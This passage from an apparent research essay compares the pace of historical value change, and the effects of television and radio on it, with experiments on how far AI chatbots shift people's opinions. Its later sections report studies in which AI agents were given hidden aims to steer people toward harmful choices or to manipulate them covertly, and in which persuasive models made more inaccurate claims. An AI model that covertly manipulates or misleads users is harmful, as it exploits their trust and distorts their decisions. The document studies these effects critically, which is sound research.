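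The change was quicker among younger women. Fernández reports that approval among White women aged 25 to 44 rose from below 20 percent in 1945 to over 80 percent in the 1970s, or about 2 points a year. This rate can't be fairly compared with the same-sex marriage trend, which looks slower, because by 1970 the age group contained none of the women from the first poll. The youngest of them were 50 by then, so approval could have risen this much without anyone changing her mind.

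Fernández explains the pattern with a model of learning. A woman in the model doesn't know whether a job would harm her marriage or her children. She has some private evidence, and she can see roughly what share of married women worked before her. When few wives work, she learns little from that share. Suppose 5 percent would work if jobs were harmless and 3 percent if they were harmful. If she can only judge the true share to within a few points, she can't tell whether jobs are harmful. Later, the two figures might be 60 and 35 percent, which she can easily tell apart. So learning is slow at first, then fast, and slow again when almost every wife who might work already does.

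In this model, higher wages immediately draw more women into jobs, and those women's experience then gives the next generation better evidence. When Fernández fitted the model to American data from 1880 to 2000, the second effect was especially large in the 1980s and 1990s.

Learning and conformity can produce the same slow-fast-slow curve, so we can't tell from the curve alone which was at work, but experiments can sometimes distinguish them. Fernández's review includes one in Saudi Arabia by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues. Most of the young married men they asked privately approved of women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Those who heard the true figure became more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Finding out what other men thought changed their behavior without needing to change their own values.

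Laws can change behavior faster still. In 1993, Norway reserved a month of paid parental leave for fathers, and the share of fathers who took leave jumped from 3 to 35 percent within the year. Spain's 13 extra days, introduced in 2007, raised the share in Catalonia from close to zero to 61 percent. Differences in values took longer to appear. About twelve years after the Spanish reform, Lídia Farré and colleagues surveyed schoolchildren and found that those born just after it were more supportive of mothers of young children having jobs than those born just before.

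The World Values Survey asks more generally how important work is in a person's life. The answers are a weak basis for measuring changes in the work ethic. Someone who has just lost their job may call work very important because they need the money, while a retiree may call it unimportant and still believe that everyone who can work should. In a country with a growing share of pensioners, work could seem to lose importance even if nobody's views had changed. Researchers who use the question to estimate how fast the work ethic has changed should at least compare people of the same age and employment status.

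### Countries have grown further apart

American figures are a poor guide to the rest of the world, and in some respects they have become less reliable. Between 1981 and 2022, national averages in World Values Survey data from 76 countries moved apart on 27 of 40 values. The spread between countries, measured as the standard deviation of their averages, rose by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 percent on euthanasia and 42 percent on the importance of obedience in children.

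In Australia's first survey, 39 percent of people listed obedience among the important qualities for a child, compared with 32 percent in Pakistan's first. In the most recent surveys, the figures were 18 percent in Australia and 49 percent in Pakistan. Because the two countries moved in opposite directions, their average barely changed.

The divergence doesn't seem to be explained by changes in which countries took part in the surveys. It also appears among 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, though most of the divergence in that group happened before the last decade. Rich Western countries moved furthest from the rest, mainly on questions of personal freedom, while neighboring countries became more alike.

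AI's influence on values in a country therefore has to be compared with the pace of past change in that country. On the values that diverged most, averages for Africa and Asia were fairly stable while those for Europe and the Americas moved steadily. A shift in attitudes to divorce that would be ordinary in Australia could be extraordinary in Pakistan. A chatbot that moved users everywhere toward the same views would also counter the divergence of recent decades, so its influence might be easier to notice by comparing countries than by looking within one.

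### Typical, fast and record paces

The table uses American figures because they can be compared with Rosenfeld's 483 questions. Short bursts of change have their own rows because the labels apply only to trends of ten years or more. Any comparison between a month-long AI experiment and a sixty-year average should allow for these bursts.

| Pace | What changed | Start and end | Period | Points per year |
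|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Median of 483 attitude questions | – | 1972–2016 | 0.24 |
| Typical | Support for legal abortion for a woman too poor for more children | 49% to 44% | 1972–2016 | −0.1 |
| Typical | Weekly attendance at religious services | 36–37% to 30–31% | 1972–2006 | −0.2 |
| Typical | Sex between unmarried people is acceptable | 53% to 65% | 2001–2026 | 0.5 |
| Fast | Divorce is acceptable | 59% to 74% | 2001–2026 | 0.6 |
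| Fast | Women who had sex before marriage by age 19 (behavior) | 6% to 75% | 1900 to about 2000 | 0.7 |
| Fast | Approval of married women's paid work | About 20% to 80% | Late 1930s to late 1990s | 1.0 |
| Fast | Gay and lesbian relationships are acceptable | 40% to 71% | 2001–2022 | 1.5 |
| Record | Religion is important in daily life | 66% to 49% | 2015–2025 | −1.7 |
| Record | Same-sex couples should have the right to marry | 12% to 59% | 1988–2016 | 1.7 |
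| Short burst | Republican support for same-sex marriage | 55% to 37% | 2022–2026 | −4.5 |
| Short burst | Gay sex is "always wrong" | 77% to 66% | 1991–1993 | −5.7 |

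## How much did mass media speed up value change?

Television's effect on values is hard to separate from that of other changes. It spread through rich countries in the same decades in which people there grew more accepting of divorce, unmarried sex and working wives, but incomes and schooling were also rising and contraception was spreading. Comparing places with and without television doesn't isolate its effect either, because broadcasters usually went first to rich cities, where people already held less traditional views.

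Economists estimate a medium's effect by comparing places that received it at different times. A signal may reach one town in 1975 and a similar town in 1985 for reasons unrelated to what people there believe, such as a hill blocking the signal or a politician giving the license to a friend. During those ten years, the second town shows roughly what would have happened in the first without the broadcasts.

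### Comparing early and late places

Suppose approval of divorce rises from 30 to 38 percent in the town with television and from 20 to 25 percent in the town without it (these numbers are invented). The estimated effect of television is 3 points, the difference between the 8-point rise in the first town and the 5-point rise in the second. The 13-point gap in the second survey doesn't measure that effect, because the towns already differed by 10 points in the first survey.

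With thousands of towns and many years, researchers fit an equation:

outcome = town effect + year effect + β × signal + other influences

The town effect accounts for fixed differences between towns, and the year effect accounts for changes shared by the whole country. The signal is 1 if the town receives the broadcasts that year and 0 if it doesn't, so β is the extra change associated with receiving them.

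The method works only if towns that got the signal early and towns that got it late would have changed at the same pace without it, an assumption called *parallel trends*. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, but they can check whether the two groups were already diverging before the signal came. They can also test whether a signal's future arrival predicts behavior today. If it does, something other than the broadcasts explains the link.

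The estimate β measures the effect of making broadcasts available, so if only four in ten households watch, the effect on viewers is about two and a half times as large. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon has shown that the equation can give misleading results when a medium's effect keeps growing, because it also uses towns that got the medium early as a comparison group for those that got it late.

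### Soap operas and births in Brazil

The birth rate in Brazil fell from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991, although the government had no policy to reduce it. Over the same years, the share of households with a television rose from 8 to 81 percent. One network, Rede Globo, made nearly all of the country's evening soap operas, or *novelas*, and people of every class watched them.

In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) coded the plots of 115 novelas. Among the main female characters aged 50 or younger, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had one. Some writers wanted to challenge traditional values, but small families were also easier to write, since a plot that follows four or five families gets unmanageable if each has six children. The novelas did not openly discuss family planning.

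Globo's signal reached 4 of 3,659 areas in 1970, about 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. It came to richer areas first, but governments handed out licenses largely as political favors, which makes it less likely that the order of arrival followed trends in births. The researchers used census records of the children living with each woman to work out the years in which she gave birth.

Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) quotes the published finding that the signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points. That is 5 percent of the average, about the same effect as 1.6 more years of schooling. The effect was stronger among poorer and less educated women, and clearest among women over 25, who seem to have stopped having children sooner rather than started later.

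The timing supports the idea that Globo lowered births. Apart from the national decline, births in an area did not dip in the ten years before Globo arrived. They fell right afterward and stayed lower by a similar amount for the next ten years. Because the effect came quickly and then stayed level, Goodman-Bacon's problem is less of a worry.

It is harder to show that the novelas mattered, rather than television in general. Parents certainly paid attention to them. In areas with the signal, there was a 33 percent chance that the twenty most popular baby names included the name of a main character from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5 percent in areas without it. But naming a daughter after a heroine doesn't show that a couple wanted a family like hers.

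La Ferrara and her colleagues also looked at SBT, a rival network that relied on imported shows, and found no significant effect on births. But this comparison is weaker than it sounds, because in areas without Globo, SBT's estimated effect was a drop of 0.4 points, nearly as large as Globo's but too imprecise to tell apart from zero.

The ages of the heroines give better evidence. In the 2008 version of the study, the signal lowered the chance of a birth by about 0.45 percentage points for most women, but by 0.75 percentage points for women within four years of the age of a leading character in the previous year's novelas. A steady trend toward smaller families can't easily explain this pattern, because the characters' ages went up and down from one season to the next.

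These findings are about behavior, because the Brazilian census didn't ask about attitudes. Alberto Chong suggested in an Inter-American Development Bank news release that the small, untroubled families on television may have made viewers want fewer children. That fits the evidence, but women may already have wanted fewer children, as with the Bradlaugh–Besant trial.

A companion study of divorce has the same ambiguity. *Television and Divorce* (Chong and La Ferrara, 2009) used Globo's expansion and the censuses of 1970, 1980 and 1991, and found that the share of women who were separated or divorced rose after the signal arrived, though only by a fraction of a percentage point. About one in eight of the novelas' leading women was divorced or separated, although Brazil legalized divorce only in 1977. The law applied everywhere at once, so the study's controls for year remove most of its influence.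 But censuses a decade apart can't show how soon the change came, and a woman who leaves her husband after watching a heroine do so may have disapproved of her own marriage rather than of marriage in general.

### Cable television in Indian villages

Unlike the Brazilian studies, *The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) followed women's stated attitudes over time. In 2001, 2002 and 2003, it surveyed 2,700 households in 180 villages in Delhi and four Indian states. Cable television arrived in 21 of the villages during that period.

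Jensen and Oster found that within about a year of cable's arrival, women accepted fewer reasons for a husband to beat his wife, had a weaker preference for sons and reported more independence. Interviewers had asked them whether a husband may beat his wife in six situations, for example if she neglects the children or cooks badly. They also asked whether the women wanted their next child to be a boy, and whether they needed permission to go to the market or visit friends.

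The effect was to reduce the number of situations in which people accepted beating by 0.16 out of six, an average of 2.7 percentage points per situation. It would be remarkable for a whole country's views on domestic violence to change that much in one year.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of the results from the original data but found reasons to trust them less. Jensen and Oster had described one of the six questions as asking about a wife whose family fails to give the expected money or jewelry. Interviewers had instead asked about a wife who misuses household money, because a suspected dowry murder was in the news and the original wording had become too sensitive. That question contributed a third of the total effect. Without it, the effect shrank to 0.11 and was only marginally significant. The share of women who rejected beating in every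 situation also didn't change, so some women may have dropped one excuse for violence while keeping others.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones also found practically no effect on women without education, who made up 54 percent of the sample. Lack of access is only part of the explanation, because even among uneducated women whose household had no television, 38 percent watched at least weekly in villages with cable, compared with 7 percent in villages without it. In Brazil, by contrast, the least educated women responded most. Perhaps novelas set in familiar Brazilian places were easier to identify with than the programs on Indian cable. The difference between the countries could also be due to chance, since the Indian estimates come from only 21 villages.

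If the result is real, attitudes changed as well as behavior, at least among educated women. But the survey can't distinguish women who changed their minds about violence from women who learned from city dramas which answer sounds respectable. It also ended within two years of cable's arrival, too early to show whether the change lasted.

### The dispute over *16 and Pregnant*

In June 2009, the American channel MTV began showing *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series about the difficulties of teenage mothers. Kearney and Levine (2015), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, estimated that it reduced teenage births by 4.3 percent over the next 18 months. That would be 24 percent of the national decline in that period. They also reported more online searches and tweets about contraception.

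The show started everywhere at once, so Kearney and Levine couldn't compare places that got it early with places that got it late. They instead compared areas where MTV had already been popular with areas where it hadn't, expecting more teenagers in the first group to watch. This comparison relies far more on the assumption of parallel trends, meaning that teenage births would have changed at the same rate in both groups without the show. But MTV's audience was not spread randomly across the country, and teenage births were already falling at different speeds in different communities.

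The economists Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner challenged this point in *Did Reality TV Really Cause a Decline in Teenage Childbearing?* The effect disappeared once they allowed births to follow different trends in areas with different ethnic composition or unemployment. They also found an "effect" in years before the program existed. In a second paper, *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, they reported that the link with searches and tweets became insignificant or negative when they included weeks without new episodes.

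In their first reply, Kearney and Levine (2016) pointed out that the critics had reproduced all their findings and disagreed only about trends. In *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner (2018)*, Kearney and Levine (2018) still maintained that the evidence for a sizable effect was strong.

Reproducing a calculation doesn't show that its assumption holds, though, and an effect that appears before its supposed cause is a serious reason to doubt it. The program may have prevented some births, but the 24 percent figure is too unreliable to use as a benchmark. Even if it were right, it would probably be little evidence about values, because a teenager who sees how exhausting a baby is may start using contraception without changing her view of what matters in life.

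### News, propaganda and a drama with a purpose

Globo and MTV were mainly trying to attract viewers. Other broadcasters have tried to persuade them.

The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan studied Fox News, a conservative American channel that began in October 1996. Local cable companies added it at different times, so by the 2000 election some towns had it and many similar towns did not. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that it raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that had it. This implies that it convinced 3 to 28 percent of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they measured the audience.

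Republicans also gained in Senate races, most of which the channel hardly covered. This suggests that viewers had moved toward the party in general and weren't just reacting to stories about one candidate. But a vote is a choice between two options on one day, and a person can switch parties without changing their views on family or religion.

German radio between the wars shows how quickly the influence of mass media can reverse. Maja Adena and her colleagues compared places with stronger and weaker radio signals. Up to 1932, the government kept the Nazis off the air, and radio slowed the growth of their vote. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took over the stations, and by the election five weeks later radio was helping the Nazis. The speed of this reversal suggests that the earlier broadcasts had not given listeners lasting democratic convictions. Antisemitic programs worked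 best where antisemitism had a long history, and backfired where it had been weak.

A new medium doesn't push values in a fixed direction. In an essay on ggd.world, the social scientist Alice Evans illustrates this with Egypt, where the Muslim Brotherhood used cheap, easily copied cassettes to spread conservative religious teaching in the 1970s and 1980s. She doesn't estimate how many people the tapes persuaded.

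The best evidence on which part of a person's thinking a broadcast changes comes from a randomized trial in Rwanda. Ten years after the genocide, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck had some communities listen to a radio drama about two feuding villages, written to reduce prejudice and encourage people to speak up against leaders who incite violence. Other communities listened to a drama about health. Both sets of communities listened in group meetings over a year, so differences between them should come from the story rather than the meetings.

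The drama changed listeners' sense of what other people in the community thought and did, for example about trusting neighbors or marrying outside one's group, but did little to change their personal beliefs. It also changed their behavior. At the end, each community received a stereo and tapes to share. Listeners to the health drama tended to leave them with a local official, while listeners to the drama about prejudice were more willing to object to this and to manage them together.

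Paluck's trial covered only about a dozen communities. It measured the effects at the end of the year, so it can't show how long they lasted. But as in the Saudi experiment on women's work, people's behavior changed even though their own convictions hardly did. The Brazilian results could have come about the same way, if novelas mainly convinced women that small families had become normal.

### How much of a national trend?

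| Medium | What changed | Estimated effect | Observed for | Share of national trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Globo, Brazil | Births (behavior) | −0.5 points in the yearly chance of a birth | 10 years after arrival | About 7% |
| Globo, Brazil | Divorce and separation (behavior) | A fraction of a point | Censuses about ten years apart | No estimate |
| Cable, India | Stated attitudes to wife-beating, among educated women | −2.7 points per situation (all women) | Under 2 years | No estimate |
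| *16 and Pregnant*, United States | Teenage births (behavior) | −4.3% (disputed) | 18 months | 24% (disputed) |
| Fox News, United States | Votes (behavior) | +0.4 to 0.7 points | Up to 4 years | No estimate |
| Radio drama, Rwanda | Beliefs about others, and behavior | Not in comparable units | 1 year | Not applicable |

La Ferrara and her colleagues' estimate that Globo accounted for 7 percent of Brazil's fertility decline is the best-supported share, and a rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. If a woman's chance of giving birth falls by 0.5 percentage points in each of 35 childbearing years, she has about 0.18 fewer children. Brazil's fertility rate fell by 2.9 children per woman between 1970 and 1991, so Globo would account for about 6 percent of the decline.

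Conditions in Brazil also favored a large effect. Globo had almost no competition, most of the country watched, and its heroines lived very differently from its viewers. As Iversen and Palmer-Jones note, researchers know little about how persuasive a broadcast is when others contradict it. A channel with strong rivals would probably account for a smaller share of a trend.

The true share could be larger, because the year effects absorb anything that television changed in the whole country at once, such as advertising or what politicians dared to say. Influence could also have spread from towns with a signal to towns without one, although La Ferrara and her colleagues found no sign that Globo's presence in a neighboring area reduced births.

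Selective publication, by contrast, tends to make measured effects too large. Journals tend to prefer clear effects, and small studies can produce them by chance. Suppose a program really changes approval by 1 point, but chance typically throws a study's estimate off by 2. Only estimates of about 4 points or more would usually be statistically significant, so any study that detected the effect would overestimate it by a factor of about four or more. Iversen and Palmer-Jones calculate that the Indian study had too few newly connected villages to detect modest effects reliably. The Brazilian births study, with more than two million yearly observations, is much less exposed to this problem, though nobody knows how many studies of other programs found no effect and were never published.

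A reasonable estimate is that a dominant new medium causes between almost none and a tenth of a large national change in values over a couple of decades.

That modest share of the change can still happen quickly. Cable shifted attitudes in Indian villages by an estimated 2.7 points within about a year, which would be faster than any long trend in American attitudes if it continued. But the one study that followed a medium's effect for a decade found a single early drop and no further change. If attitudes in the Indian villages also shifted once and then held steady, cable's contribution over ten years would average 0.27 points a year, close to the usual rate of change in answers to an American survey question.

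## How far do AI systems shift people's views and preferences?

Researchers who study AI can randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot, so unlike those who studied television, they don't need to assume parallel trends. But their experiments are usually short, and most pay people to take part.

In most of these experiments, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after using the AI. A 10-point rise in average agreement could mean that everyone moved by 10 points or that one person in ten went from 0 to 100, so it doesn't show what share of people changed their minds.

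### Arguing with a chatbot

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 AI models. In each conversation, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. After conversations that averaged nine minutes, people agreed with the model's position 9.4 points more than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the effect was 15.2 points.

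The models were most persuasive when they gave a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. But when the researchers told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent.

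Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average in Hackenburg's study. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. These results somewhat ease the fear that AI will fit its influence to each user in a way no broadcaster could. But the models in Hackenburg's study had only a person's first opinion, the reasons for it and a few facts such as age and party, while an AI companion that someone had confided in for years would have far more information about them.

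Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain in persuasion from interaction, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

Opinions of presidential candidates moved less than opinions of policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues ran experiments on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics. For the American election, they randomly assigned 2,306 people to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward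 Harris. People who already favored the chatbot's candidate moved only slightly.

David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the overall shift was a couple of points, substantially more than he would expect from campaign ads. The smaller effect makes sense because most Americans had heard years of argument about Trump by 2024, while few people in Britain have firm views on every detail of housing policy.

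*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders. In three experiments, 4,055 participants discussed British policies by text with an AI or a person, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how far each kind of persuader shifted participants' views relative to the control group.

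| Persuader | Effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Online workers picked at random | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited it to the debaters' typing speed and message length. Under those limits, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

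Among people who had opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human. Some of these switches probably happened by chance, since people's answers vary from one time to the next and a small change can move someone who started near the middle to the other side.

### How much of the shift lasts?

Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and about a third of the effect in Lin's election experiments remained after slightly more than a month. For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders.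 They hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, but it covered a longer period than earlier ones, which had stopped at two months.

These figures don't fit a steady rate of fading. If an effect shrank to 40 percent of its size every month, about one ten-thousandth of it would remain after ten months, but about one-seventh remained. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that most of the effect disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer.

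We would expect roughly this if most people have settled dispositions and drift back to them. The remaining 1.9 points could mean that everyone moved a little, or that a few people changed their minds for good. If each of those few moved 50 points, they would make up about 4 percent of the participants.

How long a shift lasts also seems to depend on the subject. In the last experiment of *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), which had 1,104 Democratic participants, those who talked with a chatbot playing a Republican felt warmer toward Republicans right away, but most of that effect was gone within a week. When Thomas Costello and colleagues had people talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, their belief fell by about a fifth and was just as low two months later. Partisans get new reasons to dislike each other from the news every day,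 while someone who has learned that a claim is false has little reason to believe it again.

The experiment that comes closest to measuring values, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, is also one of the smallest, with 53 participants in Hong Kong. They used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Lenient ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and were 4.7 two weeks later. Harsh ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and were 7.0 two weeks later.

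A shift that holds or grows over two weeks would be remarkable, given how much such effects fade in far larger studies. One possible explanation is that people who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one next time, even if nothing has happened in between. Because the chatbot always pushed toward the middle, this drift would look like persuasion. The comparison acts started near the middle on average, so they wouldn't show it. The researchers report that additional analyses ruled out this explanation, but choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have been a better safeguard. The follow-up also asked only about the same acts, so we don't know whether anyone's views changed more broadly, such as on favoritism in general.

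### Getting people to act

AI can also change what people do without changing what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people entered their name and email address on a separate website. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a neutral chat.

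The versions of the AI that changed opinions most didn't win the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. These supporters may have needed only a prompt to act on their views, much as the Bradlaugh–Besant trial may have helped couples who already wanted smaller families to have them.

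Donations followed a similar pattern to opinions. In a fourth experiment of the 2026 study of human persuaders, 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

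### Companions and confidants

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI what to argue for. In a 28-day trial by Shi and colleagues, ChatGPT had no such instructions, but people's preferences still shifted. The 981 participants were supposed to talk with it for at least five minutes a day, and were randomly assigned to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. On the first and last days, the researchers asked whether they would choose an AI for talking about personal issues, and whether they would choose a human. People could say yes to both.

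| Daily conversations | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

The groups started at different levels, so Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers. After a month, the odds of choosing AI were 3.03 times as high with personal conversations as with non-personal ones, and 2.25 times as high with open-ended ones. Someone with a 20 percent chance of choosing AI after non-personal conversations would have a 43 percent chance after personal ones. The odds of choosing a human in the personal group were 0.56 times those in the non-personal group. In the open-ended group, the decline in choosing a human was small enough to be due to chance.

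The open-ended group is the best guide to ordinary use, because most people don't get a daily list of personal questions to discuss with a chatbot. But all three groups used AI every day, so the trial measures the effect of what people discuss with AI, not the effect of using it. The analysis also includes fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people who enrolled, because the others dropped out, skipped tasks or chatted too little. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to quit. The answers are only preferences that participants stated on the last day, so they don't show whether anyone went on to confide less in friends.

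Two shorter experiments in the same paper show how easily AI's effect on preferences can be overestimated. Across both, 944 people spent five minutes describing an emotional experience to either an AI or a human stranger. Afterward, 70 percent of the AI group said they would choose AI next time, compared with 46 percent of the human group. But the paper's counts imply that about 68 percent of the AI group had preferred AI before the conversation, so their preference hardly changed. In the human group, the share fell from about 62 percent to 46 percent. The wording of the question changed slightly, but most of the gap seems to come from people who talked with a stranger and found them less judgmental than they had feared.

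Kirk and colleagues varied the AI's warmth by strengthening or weakening a pattern in the model's internal activity. Over four weeks, people who talked with the relationship-seeking versions felt about 10 points more understood than those who talked with the distant ones, and about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, while the most intense ones put people off somewhat. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations did not change how engaging or likable people found it.

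People who discussed emotional topics relied on the AI more than people who discussed politics, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. An effect that grows during daily use may not last once the use stops. Still, the effect of a single political chat, which begins to fade at once, may be a poor guide to the effect of talking to an AI companion for months.

Developers have been moving toward warmer models. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

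### Agents with a hidden aim

An AI system can also steer people toward a goal it doesn't disclose. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, talked with one of three AI agents and rated the options again. The first agent was neutral and designed to help, the second was designed to secretly promote a harmful option, and the third was designed to do the same using a list of psychological tactics.

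| People who shifted to a harmful option | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial decisions | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional decisions | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives different financial figures for two of the agents, 35.8 percent for the neutral one and 62.3 percent for the one with only a hidden aim. Those figures would shrink the gap from 33 points to about 27, which is still large. The tactics added nothing to these rates, so the hidden aim seems to have been enough. In the financial decisions, 87 percent of the people who talked with the agent with only a hidden aim still found it helpful.

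The choices were hypothetical, and the experiment measured them right after the conversation. Someone choosing an imaginary product has little reason to read reviews or ask a friend. A harmful choice also doesn't mean the person's values have changed. A shopper who picks an overpriced product on bad advice probably still wants to save money and is only mistaken about how.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine larger experiments at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The researchers gave the company's Gemini 3 Pro model covert goals in conversations about public policy, finance and health. The control group read information cards that also favored one side. This is a stricter test than using a neutral chat as the control, because both groups got slanted information but only one got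 it from an AI that could respond.

Participants then made choices with real consequences, some of them financial. The model changed both beliefs and behavior, but the results varied by topic and country. How often it used manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict how much it influenced people, so developers can't estimate an AI's influence just by counting those tactics in transcripts.

Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them protects them only partly. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, used a persuasive prompt from Hackenburg's research and found that disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. But participants in Lin's election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, and it still shifted their views.

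### Writing aids and feeds

Some AI systems can influence people without making an argument to them. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant whose suggestions favored one side. Compared with people who wrote without help, they were more likely to take that side in their posts and to favor it themselves in a survey afterward. The suggestions may work partly because people who accept them then see the view as one they have expressed themselves.

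Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues also found that biased writing assistants shift people's attitudes on societal issues. According to *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, this happened even when people were warned about the bias. Both teams measured opinions soon after the writing, so we don't know how long the shifts lasted.

Social media feeds reach far more people than chatbot experiments do, but several large tests found that changing feeds had no measurable effect on opinions. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues took a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users off the ranking algorithm and showed them the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw different content. After three months, their political attitudes and dislike of the other party were not measurably different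 from those of people who had kept the algorithm. In a related experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut what some users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, which also had no measurable effect on attitudes.

In a 2023 experiment on X, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithm moved toward conservative positions on some questions, including the war in Ukraine. People who switched away from it didn't move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after switching to the chronological feed.

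The Facebook and Instagram experiment tested only the effect of leaving the algorithm, which many participants had used for years. If an algorithm changes people's views mainly early on, by changing whom they follow, turning it off later could have no effect even if turning it on had a large one. But on X, neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off changed which party people identified with, so even the positive result there concerns opinions on current issues more than lasting loyalties. A shorter experiment on X, which moved hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds, did change their feelings toward the other party.

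### What the experiments leave out

| Experiment | What it measured | Compared with | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinions on policies | No persuasive conversation | 1 month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, against human persuaders | Opinions on policies; donations | Neutral chat with AI | 5–10 months; 4.5 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, on petitions | Signatures, donations, opinions | Neutral chat with AI | Same session |
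| Shi and colleagues, 28-day trial | Preferred confidant | Non-personal conversations with AI | Day 28 |
| Kirk and colleagues | Attachment, appeal, well-being | More distant AI | About 1 month |
| Sabour and colleagues | Imaginary choices | Neutral AI agent | Same session |
| Guess and colleagues | Political attitudes | Usual ranking algorithm | 3 months |

Almost none of these outcomes are values. The big persuasion studies measured opinions on taxes, immigration and housing, not on divorce, churchgoing or whether people have a duty to have children. Since the pace of past change varied so much by subject, we can't assume an AI that moves opinions on housing policy by 13 points would move views of marriage as much. The preference for confiding in AI is probably the closest to everyday life, but no survey measured it before chatbots existed.

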